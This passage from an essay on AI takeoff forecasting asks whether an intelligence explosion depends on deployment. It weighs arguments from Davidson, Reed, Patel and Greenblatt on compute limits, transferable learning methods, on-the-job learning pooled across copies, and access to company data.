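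A shortage of computing power could lower *r* in a similar way. Some new methods work much better in large training runs, so part of their measured benefit comes from companies scaling up training after inventing them. That part would disappear during a software explosion, because the supply of chips would barely grow. In September Davidson thought this could very plausibly block an explosion, but in November he judged the effect small, based on a guess about how companies measure progress. His example, which uses made-up numbers, compares an efficiency gain of about 3.3 times with one of 2.5 times when computing power is held constant. That would reduce *r* by about a quarter, which matters little if *r* is 2 but would prevent an explosion if it is 1.2.

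### Learning algorithms and trained models

Forethought argues that an AI developed in a data centre wouldn't necessarily be helpless elsewhere, because a method of learning can transfer even when the trained model doesn't. A model trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's method can train a model to master either game. Researchers developed the Transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robots. Evolution shaped the human brain for life on the savanna, yet people use it for string theory.

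On this view, the AI that comes out of the data centre must be able to learn law or plumbing from about as much experience as a person needs, but it doesn't have to know them already. Its developers could improve a learning method on some computer tasks, then test it on very different ones, such as the game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software or a government's convoluted IT system. If the method worked on those, they could check it on a small number of real-world jobs.

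Reed doubts that researchers could tell a good learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems like the one evolution had. Davidson replies that evolution produced people who can do office work without selecting for it, whereas AI companies can aim for transfer to new tasks and measure it. Davidson's argument is stronger, because computer tasks are varied enough to expose many bad methods. But his examples are successes, and researchers have also invented many methods that never spread beyond the problem they were made for.

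His examples also show that transferring a method doesn't transfer the data. AlphaZero learned chess in four hours because a computer can play millions of games and determine who won each one. Self-driving cars, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor studied, followed a similar path, but according to Transformer their development took decades because safety and practical limits slowed each round of learning. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, so much faster learning is possible in the physical world, but nobody yet knows how to build a machine that learns so efficiently.

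In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel doubts that automated researchers will find out soon. He finds it implausible that AI without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. The AI-written proofs of 2026 weaken this objection because they settled questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. But a proof checker can confirm a proof in minutes, while a new learning method has to prove useful across many kinds of work.

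Patel had made a similar case in a June 2025 essay, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied beneath it. Greenblatt thinks AI is bad at judging whether it has done something well and learns too little from each attempt. He sees both weaknesses as matters of degree that are already improving, and expects AI to automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best people. He also estimates that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, while companies would soon be using 10²⁷ in a single training run. An AI that learned as much as a person from the same amount of computing could therefore fit more than 3,000 lifetimes of learning into one run.

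### Deployment as the engine

Reed sees deployment as a slow and expensive condition that AI has to meet, but Dwarkesh Patel (2025) thinks it could cause an intelligence explosion. He thinks today's models are hard to use as employees because they don't improve with experience. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong, which would never teach anyone to play.

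If AI could learn on the job as people do, copies of it could work in thousands of occupations at once and pool what they learned. Patel calls the result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". One AI would in effect be learning every job in the world, and could become superintelligent quite quickly without further progress in algorithms. A company might send out specialised copies and periodically train a central model on what they all learned.

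This kind of learning would combine all three kinds of information. A copy working as a video editor would see its employer's corrections, record how it did the work and find out how many people watched the result. Patel's explosion therefore needs deployment by definition, but it also needs a method of learning that doesn't exist yet. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work as easily as people do, and that December he thought it might take another 5 to 10 years.

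Pooling also has diminishing returns. Patel expects the first 1,000 copies working as consultants to learn a great deal and the next 1,000 to add less. Suppose each copy does 100 jobs, and an important problem comes up once in 50,000 jobs. The first 1,000 copies have an 86% chance of encountering it, and the next 1,000 raise that chance by only 12 percentage points. After that, the company gains little from a wider release unless it is looking for very rare problems.

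Patel doesn't expect the first company to build AI that learns on the job to pull far ahead of its competitors. Feedback from chatbot users was supposed to give the market leader a growing advantage, but the leading companies have stayed close together so far. They copy one another's methods quickly, and he expects them to do the same here.

An *AI 2027* co-author replied to the same essay and expects research done by AI to bring such learning forward by several years. In that forecast, companies retrain their models weekly at first, then daily, with a growing share of data from real work. Deployment would then begin to matter during the explosion, after faster AI research had made that kind of learning possible.

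### Learning everyone else's job

The claim that progress must wait for deployment is weak for AI research but much stronger for the rest of the economy, which AI reaches in Davidson's third phase. AI would enter that phase with excellent research skills but little knowledge of how most people do their jobs. Forethought still expects AI to learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the intelligence explosion.

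Davidson estimates that if 1,000 people in an occupation wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. That is plenty for an AI that learns as efficiently as a person. But covering 1,000 occupations this way would require a million volunteers, many of whom would be training their own replacements. For skills specific to a single role, AI would have to follow the one person who does the job, like an apprentice, and could learn no faster than the work came in.

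Companies may also refuse to share their records, because their knowledge often keeps them ahead of competitors. AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. Reed thinks this gives owners of good data much more power than they realise, and that AI companies may respond by entering industries and running businesses themselves.

Davidson expects most companies to eventually let AI learn from their data. An AI company could offer a data owner more, perhaps in shares, than the owner would ever earn from the data. Or it could train a separate copy of its model that works only for that owner and keeps its secrets. Once one company in an industry had such a copy, its competitors would find it hard to keep refusing. However, separate copies would learn more slowly because they couldn't pool what they knew, and the intelligence explosion Patel describes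 depends on pooling.

Davidson acknowledges that owners may distrust an AI company's promises, employees may resist and the law may cause delays. Even if everyone cooperates, some of the needed information will arrive late. An investment may take five years to fail, and a building even longer to leak. AI could learn from past investments and buildings, but when it used a new method, it would have to wait for the results, as people do.
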